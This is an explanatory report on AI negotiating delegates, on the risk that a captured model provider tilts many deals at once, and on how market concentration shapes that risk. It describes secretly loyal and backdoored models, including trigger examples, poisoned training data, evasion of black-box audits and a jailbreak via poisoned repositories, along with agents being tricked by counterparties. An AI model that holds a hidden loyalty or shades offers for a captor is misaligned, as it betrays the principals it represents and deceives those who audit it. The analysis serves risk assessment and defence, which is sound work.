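# Concentration among AI delegate providers: how one captured provider could sway many negotiations, and what provider diversity can do about it

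## What is an AI delegate, and how can its provider be captured?

An AI delegate is an AI system that negotiates on someone's behalf and can commit them to a deal. The party it represents is its principal, which may be a person, a firm, a government or a community. The delegate's provider is the company that trains or serves the model (the neural network that produces the delegate's offers and replies). Principals usually write the delegate's instructions but rarely help make the model. One provider's model can run many delegates at the same time, for unconnected principals with different aims. If somebody secretly alters that model to favour their own interests, all of those negotiations can shift in their favour at once. The danger grows when a few companies supply most of the models. Using more providers is an obvious remedy, though it has drawbacks.

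AI delegates already negotiate real deals. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), from the payments and commerce news site PYMNTS, describes agents that negotiate and close supplier contracts at companies still working out how much authority to give software. *Project Deal* (2026) gives a more detailed account of an experiment in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had Claude trade on behalf of 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each person for under ten minutes about what they would buy and sell, and the answers shaped the instructions for that person's agent. The agents then haggled over the office chat system and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, for things like a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls, without going back to a human for approval. Anthropic added that it does not think real deployments should work this way. *Les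 agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Anthropic was preparing to launch its own bargaining agents and was asking law firms how they defend a client without crushing the other side.

### Delegates, advisers and coaches

Unlike other AI help with bargaining, a delegate can commit its user. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In groups of three, 243 people played three games of trading coloured chips, whose value differed from player to player and was private. An Advisor proposed a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but could not change or veto the move. Players chose each turn whether to use the AI.

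When the researchers asked which mode people would want again, 44% picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, while 21% wanted none of them. In an earlier study, groups without AI had reached about 54% of the largest gain the game allowed. Access to the Delegate raised that by about 8 percentage points, while the Coach and even the more popular Advisor made no measurable difference. The Delegate's gain is only suggestive, because it is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correction for the three comparisons (p = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter", meaning that people toned down or ignored the AI's offers.

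The same filter is an imperfect safeguard against a dishonest model. A human sees the offer before it binds, but Advisor users who asked for a proposal sent it unchanged 71% of the time. When they did edit it, they more often shrank the trade than enlarged it, which looks like caution about size rather than a search for bias. A dishonest adviser would therefore probably get most of its suggestions through. A dishonest delegate doesn't face even this check, because the deal is done by the time the principal reads its reasons. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each move waits in a queue and goes ahead unless the principal vetoes it. They also warn that much of the benefit disappears if the principal feels obliged to check everything.

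### Communities bargaining over a river

Suppose several communities share a river basin. One community upstream holds the headwater forest sacred and wants no dam in it. Another downstream lives by irrigated farming, and its first concern is the families who would be ruined in a dry decade. Each appoints an AI delegate, and the two delegates negotiate where a dam may be built and how much water each community may draw for the next ninety-nine years. Other communities, in this basin and elsewhere, are doing the same, many through delegates from the same provider.

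They are partly engaged in moral trade, which Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In Ord's example, Victoria, a vegetarian, starts giving 1% of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul, who cares about poverty but not about animals, gives up meat. Both think the deal makes the world better.

Victoria and Paul can each call off their arrangement at any time, but the river communities can't. Once a reservoir has covered the valley, no renegotiation will bring the forest back, and a water right that towns and farms have built on for thirty years is nearly as hard to undo. A sacred forest also has no market price, so the upstream community has little to check its settlement against. Ord describes a further difficulty, which he calls counterfactual trust, in that Paul has to believe Victoria would not have given the money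 anyway. A disloyal delegate could easily harm its community by letting slip that the community would have left the forest standing anyway, since the other side would then have no more reason to pay for it.

### The layers of supply

An offer from the upstream delegate passes through several layers of technology before it reaches the other side, and a different company may control each layer.

The lowest layer is the base model, which determines how the delegate reads a message, what it proposes and when it concedes. Whoever controls the model's training can give it a bias that carries over to every delegate built on it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from secret modification, points out that security tools can flag a hostile change in ordinary software, whereas poisoned training data becomes part of the model's learned behaviour.

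The model runs on a cloud host's computers, which may belong to the provider or to another firm. A dishonest host could read the community's confidential limits, secretly add an instruction, or run a different model from the one the community pays for. The community could easily miss such a swap. In two of the four parallel versions of Anthropic's marketplace, each participant had a 50% chance of getting a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody told the participants, and those with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage.

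The agent software around the model holds the community's instructions, the record of the talks and the rule for when to consult a human. Someone in control of it could lower the price at which the delegate walks away, or remove the village council's sign-off. Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on its results. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. If that holds more widely, a saboteur in control of this software would change the delegate's price limits rather than its tone.

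The last part is the delegate's tools, which include river-flow forecasts, land registries, price data, and the system that signs the contract. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn that outsiders can steer an agent by feeding it selected data through the interfaces it uses to look up information. A forecast that understates the dry years would lead even a loyal delegate to sell its community's water too cheaply.

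The word "provider" covers the model and its hosting. Tampering with the agent software or the tools can hurt a single community just as badly, but it usually reaches fewer principals, unless everybody uses the same forecast service or agent software.

### Capture, and the routes to it

A provider is captured when it, or its model, comes to serve the interests of someone else, the captor, without the principals' knowledge. The captor need not be a party to the negotiation. In the river basin, it could be a construction firm that wants the dam or an investor buying up farmland. The tilt is the share of a deal's value that the captured delegate shifts away from its principal. If a settlement is worth 100 units and the captured delegate wins 47 where an honest one would have won 50, the tilt is 3%. A principal who sees only the 47 could easily attribute it to a tough opponent.

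Stocker and Lehr use the broader term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose aims an agent may serve alongside its user's. Some of this influence is open, so a careful user can allow for it. Capture is secret influence, and it could happen in several ways.

- The owner's choice: the people who control the provider may want the tilt themselves, for their business or their politics.
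- A side payment: a third party pays the provider for favourable treatment. Stocker and Lehr think advertisers may move their budgets from websites into AI development once agents do the browsing, which would open new channels for covert influence.
- An insider: an employee with access to the training process or the live system changes the model without the company's knowledge.
- State pressure: a government with power over the company demands the change, and may forbid the company to talk about it.
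- Tampered training: an outsider plants text where the provider will gather its training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this to the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, using public code repositories, so that users could get past its safety limits. They also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

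If an insider or a planted document compromises the model, the provider is a victim too. Its managers may sincerely vouch for the model, so the provider's reputation for honesty is limited evidence that the model can be trusted.

### Weak delegates and tricked delegates

Most bad deals will have more ordinary causes than capture, such as a weaker model. In *Project Deal*, the same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Across items that sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, against a median price of $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports that weaker seller agents earned up to 14% less profit than in negotiations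 between equals.

This is incompetence, which differs from capture in who gains from the principal's losses. A weak delegate loses to whoever it faces, while a captured one loses in the captor's favour and may bargain superbly when the captor has no stake. The two can look the same within a single deal, and the unnoticed losses in Anthropic's market suggest that principals would also miss a tilt of similar size. Buying a stronger model helps only with incompetence. *Loyal Agents* (2026), a study of how to train agents to protect a principal's interests, finds that training for capability alone does not carry over into loyalty. Loyalty there means staying useful while guarding information that an opponent could exploit, and a skilled negotiator can deliberately fail to do that.

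A counterparty can also trick a delegate that hasn't been captured. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) recounts how journalists in the Wall Street Journal newsroom talked an AI agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Anthropic lists a related danger, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. Such tricks somewhat resemble capture, because a trick that works on one copy of a model may well work on the others. But the trickster has to get a message to each delegate, while a captor who works through the model needs no contact with the negotiation. The provider also has a strong incentive to fix the vulnerability once it learns of it.

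### Secret loyalty

The form of capture that has drawn the most attention from AI researchers is a secret loyalty in the model itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests when nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. (The paper calls this actor the "principal"; for AI delegates, it is the captor.) The paper distinguishes secret loyalties from open ones, such as a rule in a provider's published guidelines, which customers and regulators can see and object to. It also distinguishes them from emergent misalignment, where a model picks up bad aims that nobody intended. Because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, defenders can test for it by checking whether the model treats one company or country differently from comparable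 ones.

Their own summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have caused the loyalty intentionally. In the best-known real case, in July 2025, Grok 4, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive queries. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that is right, Grok 4 had no secret loyalty in the strict sense, though users could hardly have told whether the behavior was intended.

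Secret loyalties vary along two dimensions. Activation breadth is how widely the loyalty switches on, from a single trigger such as a password to a constant watch for opportunities. Action breadth is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed act to whatever would help the captor most. In the river basin the four combinations might look like this:

| | Fixed action | Free choice of action |
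|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | When a draft names a certain parcel of land, the delegate cuts its asking price by 5% | When the captor's dam company comes up, the delegate looks for the concession that helps it most |
| Wide activation | In every contract, the delegate inserts a clause sending disputes to an arbitrator the captor controls | In every negotiation, the delegate works out whether the captor has a stake and shades its offers to suit |

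A captor who cannot foresee which communities will bargain, or over what, would want the broad loyalty in the bottom right-hand corner. Experiments have mostly tested narrow loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained loyalties that activate under specific conditions into three sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models that anyone can download. Auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to find these loyalties. Kwon and colleagues treat it as an open question whether current methods can produce broad ones. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models at the time of their report lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker over long periods and across many situations, but might acquire them in the near future. Slightly skewing an offer requires much less awareness and agency, because a competent delegate already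 weighs the interests of every party to the negotiation, and the captor only needs it to weigh one more set.

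## How concentrated is the supply of AI delegates?

The damage a captured provider could do depends heavily on how many principals rely on it. No company or regulator publishes the share of AI-run negotiations that each provider handles. The closest evidence comes from the markets for consumer chatbots and for the models that large companies pay to use. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, leads both, with about half the market by most measures and more than 80% by one.

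### The concentration index

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each provider's market share and adding up the squares. The result, H, is 1 when one provider has the whole market, 0.25 when four providers have a quarter each (4 × 0.25²), and close to 0 when there are many small ones. Regulators multiply it by 10,000 and call it the HHI, so 0.25 becomes 2,500. Large shares dominate the sum. A provider with half the market adds 0.25, while ten providers with 5% each add only 0.025 in total.

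Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal-sized providers that would make a market just as concentrated. H is also the chance that two customers picked at random have the same provider, so in negotiations it approximates how often the delegates on both sides of a deal between strangers would run on the same company's models.

### Consumer assistants

Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimates each assistant's share of unique users across mobile apps and the web. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's summary of its findings, reports that ChatGPT fell below 50% on this measure for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May, according to Tech Digest, ChatGPT had 46.4%, Google's Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%, and every other assistant had less than 5%. The three leaders alone give

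H = 0.464² + 0.277² + 0.103² = 0.215 + 0.077 + 0.011 = 0.303

The other 15.6% of the market would add less than 0.008 to H, even if three assistants had almost 5% each and a fourth had the remainder. H therefore lies between 0.30 and 0.31, roughly its value in a market with three equal providers and a small fourth.

More recent figures count website visits instead of people. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) uses estimates for October 2026 from Similarweb, a traffic-measurement firm. ChatGPT had 56.6% of visits to the seven assistants covered, Gemini 24.7%, Claude 11.7%, DeepSeek 3.5%, Grok 1.9%, Perplexity 0.8% and Microsoft Copilot 0.7%. These shares give an H of about 0.40, equivalent to two and a half equal providers, and ChatGPT alone contributes 0.32 of that. H is about 0.45 in the United States. In September it was about 0.50 in the United Kingdom and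 0.40 in Italy, where Gemini was slightly ahead of ChatGPT.

The market looks far more concentrated if app sessions are counted along with website visits. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers an analysis of six chatbots in September 2026 by Graphite, a research and marketing company, which also used Similarweb data. ChatGPT had more than 81% of all sessions and no rival had 10%, so H was at least 0.66.

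The gap between 0.30 and 0.66 arises largely because Sensor Tower counts each person once a month no matter how often they return, and ChatGPT's users return often. Huang gives average use as about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. If those averages hold for everyone in Sensor Tower's May count, ChatGPT has about 71% of the time people spend with the three leaders, and H among those three is about 0.56. For delegates, the number of unique users is probably a better measure of how many principals would be exposed by capturing one provider, while the number of sessions is probably a better measure of how many deals would be.

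The choice of measure can also change who comes third. Fortune (2026) put Grok's share of the app market at 15.2% early in the year, when Grok had 3.5% of web visits. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* found that 17% of US adults had ever used Copilot and 6% had used Claude, although Claude now gets about 13 times as many US web visits as Copilot. Many people use several chatbots, so Pew's percentages overlap and squaring them to measure concentration would be meaningless. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that neither visits nor minutes measure how much text a model processes. This matters for delegates because one that haggles for a week while its principal does other things may generate no visits.

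### Business use

Companies are likely to delegate larger deals than consumers do, but the evidence on which models they use is thinner. In January 2026, Wang, Kahl and Xu published *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, reporting a survey of executives at 100 companies with revenue of at least $500 million each. OpenAI received about 56% of these companies' spending on models. About 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models in live products or operations, and 44% used Anthropic's.

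OpenAI's 56% share of spending contributes 0.31 to H. If Anthropic and Google split the rest evenly, H would be 0.41. If a single rival received all the rest, H would reach its maximum of 0.51. So business spending looks about as concentrated as consumer web visits.

The 56% figure has several weaknesses. Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI, as Wang and colleagues disclose. They compared their results with a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, in which around 85% had adopted OpenAI and 55% Anthropic, but those figures measure adoption rather than spending. The sample was not random and may lean towards companies unusually advanced in AI. It also left out AI coding startups. The respondents expected Anthropic and Google to keep gaining, so OpenAI's share may well be lower by now.

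The same survey found that 81% of companies were using three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. That count includes models that a company is only testing, and companies tend to choose different models for different jobs. OpenAI led in general chatbots and customer support, and Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. So a company with three model families could easily run all of its supplier negotiations on one of them.

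Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could spread the market more widely. But Wang and colleagues found that large companies' preference for closed models had grown steadily since March 2024. Executives cited the pace of improvement, their own shortage of AI staff, and data security, which surprised Wang and colleagues. Startups often use open models that they have adapted themselves. According to some reports, traffic through routing services, which pass each request to one of many models, shifted towards open-weight models in 2026. Even if those reports are right, the shift might come from startups and independent developers, so it would be weak evidence about large companies.

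| What the figure counts | Date | OpenAI's share | H | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique users, apps and web | May 2026 | 46.4% | 0.30–0.31 | Tech Digest |
| Web visits, seven assistants | October 2026 | 56.6% | 0.40 | Momentic |
| Web and app sessions, six assistants | September 2026 | over 81% | at least 0.66 | EconoTimes |
| Model spending, 100 large companies | January 2026 | about 56% | 0.31–0.51 | Wang and colleagues |

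### Many products, few models

All of these figures could understate the concentration of delegates, because companies that sell delegates often don't make the models inside them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues' study of the economics of AI agents, *The Coasean Singularity?*, distinguishes companies that build their own base models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from companies that adapt someone else's, such as Decagon, Harvey and Sierra.

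Suppose ten companies each sell a tenth of all delegates. Counted by product, H is 0.10, which looks very safe. But suppose six of the ten run on one company's base model, three on another's and one on a third company's. Counted by model, H is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. If the two bigger model companies rent their computers from the same cloud host and the third uses a different one, H at that layer is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Which number matters depends on which layer the captor targets. A captor who bribes one seller affects a tenth of the market, but one who controls the larger cloud host could in principle reach nine tenths. Market research mostly counts products, because that is what customers see.

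Provider shares can also overstate how many customers a compromised model would reach. A company usually has several models in service, and its customers switch to new ones at different times. In January, Wang and colleagues found that 46% of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 or its Pro version in live use, while many still relied on older families. A loyalty hidden in a single release would not reach customers who were still using only older models. This is only slightly reassuring, because an insider or a poisoned dataset could affect one release after another.

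### Would the market tip?

Even if several providers share the market today, one might come to dominate it. A market tips when customers choose a supplier because it is already ahead, which extends its lead. Agranat and Gal (2025) argue in *Fueling Concentration* that markets for AI agents are prone to tipping, for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the technology.

Agranat and Gal start by observing that anyone who lets an agent buy for them also hands over their power to walk away. One shopper who refuses to buy a flashlight at the American retailer Target is no threat to it, but an agent that buys for a quarter of Target's customers can demand a discount because it could send them all elsewhere. It can also pool purchases across goods, using tomato buyers' business to get flashlight buyers a better price. The bigger agent therefore gets better terms, which draw in new users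 and users of other agents, and these add to its bargaining power. Network scientists call this preferential attachment, and it tends to produce a few very large hubs. Agranat and Gal add that competition law might not apply in time, since an agent with 25% of buyers is well below the usual threshold for a monopoly case.

So far, consumer assistants have not followed this path. Calculated from Momentic's market share figures, H for web visits fell from about 0.64 in May 2025 to 0.47 in January 2026 and 0.38 in April 2026. ChatGPT's traffic stayed between 5.35 and 6.17 billion visits a month from July 2025 to October 2026, and its share fell because Gemini and Claude grew. Users have also left the leader in large numbers for reasons unrelated to bargaining power. Huang reports that ChatGPT uninstalls rose to roughly 200% above their average in the second week of March 2026, after OpenAI made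 an agreement with the US Department of War. Many of those users appeared to move to Claude.

Daniel McCarthy of the University of Maryland and three co-authors reached a similar conclusion from worldwide app data for May 2023 to December 2025. The university's Smith School reports in *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) that every major model launch coincided with growth across the whole market, and that the researchers found little sign that one assistant grew at another's expense. But they also warned that this might not last once market growth slowed.

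There are some signs that they were right to worry. Momentic's seven assistants are no longer all growing. Their combined traffic was roughly flat from March to September 2026. Between May and October, ChatGPT gained 483 million monthly visits and Claude 301 million, while the other five together lost 467 million. However, H has risen only slightly since April, from 0.38 to 0.40, and the market is still far from tipping toward a single provider.

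A larger problem is that none of this evidence tests Agranat and Gal's mechanism, which requires an agent that bargains for its users as a bloc. People mostly use today's assistants individually, and for things other than bargaining. Even the Claude agents in Anthropic's office marketplace each haggled for a single employee. A fall in ChatGPT's share shows that the most popular chatbot won't necessarily stay the most popular, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen once a delegate could threaten to take a million customers elsewhere.

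Pooling could also work only in some settings. It suits retail, where many people want similar goods from the same sellers. It would do little for the upstream community in the river basin, because its forest is unlike anything else on offer and its downstream neighbours don't care how much the provider's other customers buy. A provider that represents both sides of a negotiation also can't use its size to get better terms for both. And the bargaining power would belong to whoever runs the delegate product, which may not be the company that trained the model. A single dominant shopping agent could run on several companies' models, in which case supply would be concentrated among delegate products but not among models.

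*Generative AI* (2026), a report that the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, concludes that the evidence up to October 2026 is consistent with effective competition. It cites rapidly falling prices, frequent changes in market leader, and startups that capture most new revenue from applications. Even if this is right, the supply of delegates could still be concentrated. Three companies can compete fiercely on price while most principals depend on one of them, and a startup that builds its product on a large company's model increases the number of sellers but not the number of underlying models.

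Concentration could persist even if the market doesn't tip, because training a base model is so expensive. Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether successful sellers of agents will have to build their own base models. If they do, the agent market will probably be about as concentrated as the model market already is. Training costs seem more likely than pooled bargaining to produce a few dominant providers of delegates, since they already keep most companies out of the model market, while pooled bargaining by AI agents is still mostly a prediction.

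### Borrowed delegates and personal delegates

How many principals share a delegate also depends on who brings it to the negotiation. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, distinguish "bring-your-own" agents from "bowling-shoe" agents, which the venue lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. Someone who sends a Claude-based agent to shop at both Walmart and Amazon has brought their own. The agent carries its user's instructions and data from site to site, and neither shop controls how it works. Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky are bowling-shoe agents, shopping assistants provided by the shops themselves.

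A personal agent can compare rival platforms, keeps its user's preferences private and is more likely to act in the user's interest. But the user has to pay for it and maintain it, and a platform may slow it down or block it. A platform's own agent needs no setup and can use data that outsiders never see, so it may well perform better there. But it may also ignore better offers elsewhere, or steer people towards whatever earns the platform most, which amounts to capture if the platform hides it. Huang reports that Rufus users are nearly twice as likely to buy as other Amazon customers. Rufus may be helpful or persuasive, or people who are ready to buy may just be more likely to open it.

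Platforms have some power over which kind of agent people use. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some may eventually refuse direct access and require everyone to use an agent the platform prefers. Retail offers early hints of this. According to Huang, AI assistants account for a smaller share of visitors to Amazon than to Walmart or Target, because Amazon limits what outside AI systems can read on its site.

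Market-wide figures miss concentration within individual marketplaces. If a marketplace requires its users to use its own delegate, H inside that marketplace is 1, however many providers compete outside it, and the same model may bargain for both the buyer and the seller. A captor could control that market by capturing only the platform. Personal delegates avoid this problem, but capturing a popular provider would then affect every marketplace its users visit.

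Bringing one's own delegate doesn't remove conflicts of interest either, because the companies that supply delegates have other customers. ChatGPT now carries advertising, and in the third quarter of 2026 its biggest advertiser was the travel company Expedia and its third biggest was Booking Holdings, as 吳 reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰* (2026). A delegate that books hotels would be bargaining with companies that pay its provider, which gives the provider a motive to favour them in ways users are less likely to notice than advertisements.

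In the river basin, the platform might be a development bank that finances the dam and offers every community a free delegate to negotiate the terms. A poor community would find that hard to turn down, particularly if the delegate came with the best river-flow data. But the bank wants the loan to go ahead, and if every community accepted, it would have supplied all their negotiators.

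## How does market concentration change the damage from one capture?

Suppose a captor has an independent 5% chance of capturing each provider. Anyone who picks a provider at random then has a 5% chance of getting a captured delegate, whether the market has one provider or a hundred. Concentration therefore leaves the average number of victims the same but changes how many people are harmed at once. With a single provider, everybody loses 5% of the time and nobody loses the other 95%. With a hundred equal providers, somebody almost certainly loses, but rarely more than a small minority.

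The 5% is an illustration, because nobody knows how often providers will be captured. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models similar dangers in finance. It calls estimating them from real deployments a "hard, unsolved problem" and warns readers not to treat its figures as forecasts.

### The average and the spread

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the providers' market shares, and let X₁, X₂ and so on equal 1 for each captured provider and 0 for the others. The captured share of all delegates is then

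F = s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + …

Each X has an average of p, the probability of capture. Since the market shares add up to 1, the average of F is also p, however the providers divide the market. The variance of F, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average, does depend on the division. Each X has a variance of p(1 − p). Multiplying X by s multiplies its variance by s², and the variances of independent quantities add up. So

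variance of F = p(1 − p)(s₁² + s₂² + …) = p(1 − p)H

When p is 5%, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 22 percentage points under a monopoly and 7 with ten equal providers. At an H of 0.30, which is roughly the value for consumer assistants in May 2026, it is 12. These figures assume that captures are independent, which they would not be if, for example, several providers trained on the same poisoned dataset.

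Investors distinguish between risks that cancel out across a large portfolio and risks that don't. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* applies this distinction to AI agents: faults average out when each agent runs its own model, but a fault in a shared model reaches every agent at once. Real markets fall between these two cases, and H measures where. Adding a million principals would not reduce the variance if they joined the existing providers in the existing proportions. The variance falls only if principals are spread more evenly or over more providers.

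The variance is a poor guide to the risk of disaster, though, because capturing a provider adds its whole share of delegates to F at once. The next table gives the chance that a captor controls at least a given share of delegates, again with p at 5%.

| Captured share of delegates | One provider | Consumer shares, May 2026 | Ten equal providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
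| At least 20% | 5% | 10% | 8.6% |
| At least 40% | 5% | 5% | 0.1% |

ChatGPT had 46% of users in May, so capturing OpenAI alone would be enough to reach the bottom row of the table. With ten equal providers, four would have to be captured at once. Dividing the market this way makes small incidents much more common and large ones about fifty times less common.

That advantage is much greater when p is low and capture is already rare. If p is 1%, ten equal providers make the capture of 40% of delegates about 5,000 times less likely than it is with the May shares. If p is 20%, the chance is 12% with ten equal providers and about 22% with the May shares.

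### When the spread matters

Concentration matters if simultaneous losses do more harm than the same number of separate ones, and there are good reasons to think they do. If harm is simply proportional to the number of tilted deals, ten providers are no better than one. But a river community that loses water because its delegate was disloyal can ask its neighbours for help in a dry year only if they haven't lost theirs in the same way. A captor that gains a few parcels of farmland makes a profit, while one that gains parcels all along the river may end up controlling the water. A widespread tilt is also harder to notice. If nearly half of all deals lean the same way, the going rate moves with them, and a principal who compares a bad deal with the market will find it normal.

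Insurers have a similar problem. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who warns that insurers might absorb one client's large loss but cannot easily price losses that would hit many clients at once if an AI provider failed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. Even if the three had equal shares, H would be at least 0.21.

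As a rough way to allow for this, suppose harm grows with the square of the captured share, so that capturing twice as many delegates does four times the damage. The average harm is then proportional to

p² + p(1 − p)H

which is 0.0073 for ten equal providers, 0.0168 when H is 0.30 and 0.05 for a monopoly. On this assumption a market like that of May 2026 is a little over twice as dangerous as one with ten equal providers, and a monopoly almost seven times as dangerous. Nobody has measured how harm really grows, so these ratios are only a guide.

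### Captured delegates on both sides

When two parties picked at random share a provider, which happens with probability H, a single capture gives the captor both delegates. With probability 1 − H they use different providers, and it takes two captures. So the chance that both sides have a captured delegate is

pH + p²(1 − H)

This is the average harm above, rearranged. (F² is the chance that two delegates picked at random are both captured.) The chance that at least one side has a captured delegate is 2p minus this amount.

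| Market | Both sides captured | At least one side captured |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 5% | 5% |
| H = 0.30 | 1.7% | 8.3% |
| Ten equal providers | 0.7% | 9.3% |

Concentration therefore makes deals with at least one captured delegate slightly rarer, but deals with two much more common. Which effect matters more depends on whether the captor is a party to the deal. A captor who is a party needs only the other side's delegate. An outside captor, such as the construction firm that wants the dam, has more trouble if one delegate is honest, because that delegate might object to a clause sending every dispute to an arbitrator nobody has heard of. If both delegates serve the firm, neither objects, and each community may take the other's consent as a sign that the clause is fair.

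The formula also assumes that parties meet at random. Inside a marketplace that imposes its own delegate, every capture is two-sided.

### The captor's arithmetic

So far p has been the same for every provider, but captors choose their targets. Suppose AI delegates strike a million deals a year worth $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total, and a captor can tilt each deal it reaches to gain 1% of its value. Capturing a provider with 46% of the deals would bring in $4.6 million a year, while capturing one with 10% would bring in $1 million. If capturing either provider costs $2 million, a captor interested in a single year's profit would attack only the large one. In a market of ten equal providers, the captor would have to spend $10 million on five captures to reach half of the deals and gain $5 million a year.

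In general, capturing a provider is profitable when its market share exceeds the cost of capture divided by the product of the tilt and the total value of the deals. In this example the threshold is 20%. Higher stakes lower the threshold. If the same million deals were worth $10,000 each, it would be 2%, and all ten small providers would be worth attacking. Diversity therefore discourages a captor seeking modest profits much more than one seeking something as valuable as control of a region's water for ninety-nine years.

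A larger provider also lets the captor earn the same amount with a smaller tilt, which is harder to detect. To earn $1 million, the captor needs a tilt of 1% at a provider with a tenth of the market, but only about 0.22% at one with 46%. The number of deals an investigator must examine to detect a tilt is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the smaller tilt takes about 21 times as many deals to detect, while the larger provider has only 4.6 times as many to examine.

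This arithmetic assumes that a large provider is no harder or more expensive to capture than a small one. That roughly holds for planting documents in training data and probably holds for recruiting an insider. Banerjee and Aarne describe a scenario set in late 2028 in which Chinese intelligence has spent billions breaking into thousands of software projects, each of which took dedicated effort. By then a handful of AI agents write most American code, so subverting one model achieves as much as all those break-ins. The assumption is less plausible for side payments, because the owners of a company with half the market have more business to lose if the arrangement comes out and would presumably want more money. If the payment rises in proportion to market share, capturing the large provider buys no more influence per dollar than capturing a small one.

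Computer security offers a precedent for attackers choosing targets by size. O'Donnell (2008), in *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)*, used game theory to predict when criminals would start writing malicious software for Macs. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, conclude from this model that if Windows and the Mac were equally vulnerable, rational attackers would not target the Mac until it had at least a sixth of the market. They would switch only when Windows' better protection outweighed its larger number of users.

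In May, ChatGPT had about 1.7 times as many users as Gemini. A captor who multiplies reach by the chance of success would prefer Gemini if an attempt to capture Google were more than about 1.7 times as likely to succeed as an attempt to capture OpenAI. That isn't a large difference, so a captor might easily choose the second-largest provider.

When the probability of capture differs between providers, the average captured share is the sum of each provider's market share times its own probability, rather than a fixed p. If larger providers attract more attacks and defend themselves no better, concentration raises the average as well as the spread, but if they defend themselves much better, it could lower both.

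### The dispute over software monocultures

Security experts debated a very similar question when nearly every personal computer ran Windows. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance endangered national security. Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002, so a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) could exploit the same weaknesses on almost every computer it reached. Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but only having different kinds of computers helps against an attack that works on all the spares too.

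The same applies to a principal who hires a second delegate to check the first. If both run on the same model, the checker may well share the loyalty it is supposed to detect. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, and list it among the ways a single organisation's agents can fail together.

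The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which published the 2003 report, had already raised the security argument during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, though it said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. RBB Economics was also working for the CCIA when it found in 2026 that competition in generative AI was effective.

The most obvious reply was that diversity costs money. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), a published exchange between the two, Dave Aucsmith pointed out that airlines standardise their fleets because it makes aircraft cheaper to buy, fly and maintain, even though a design fault could ground every aircraft of the same type.

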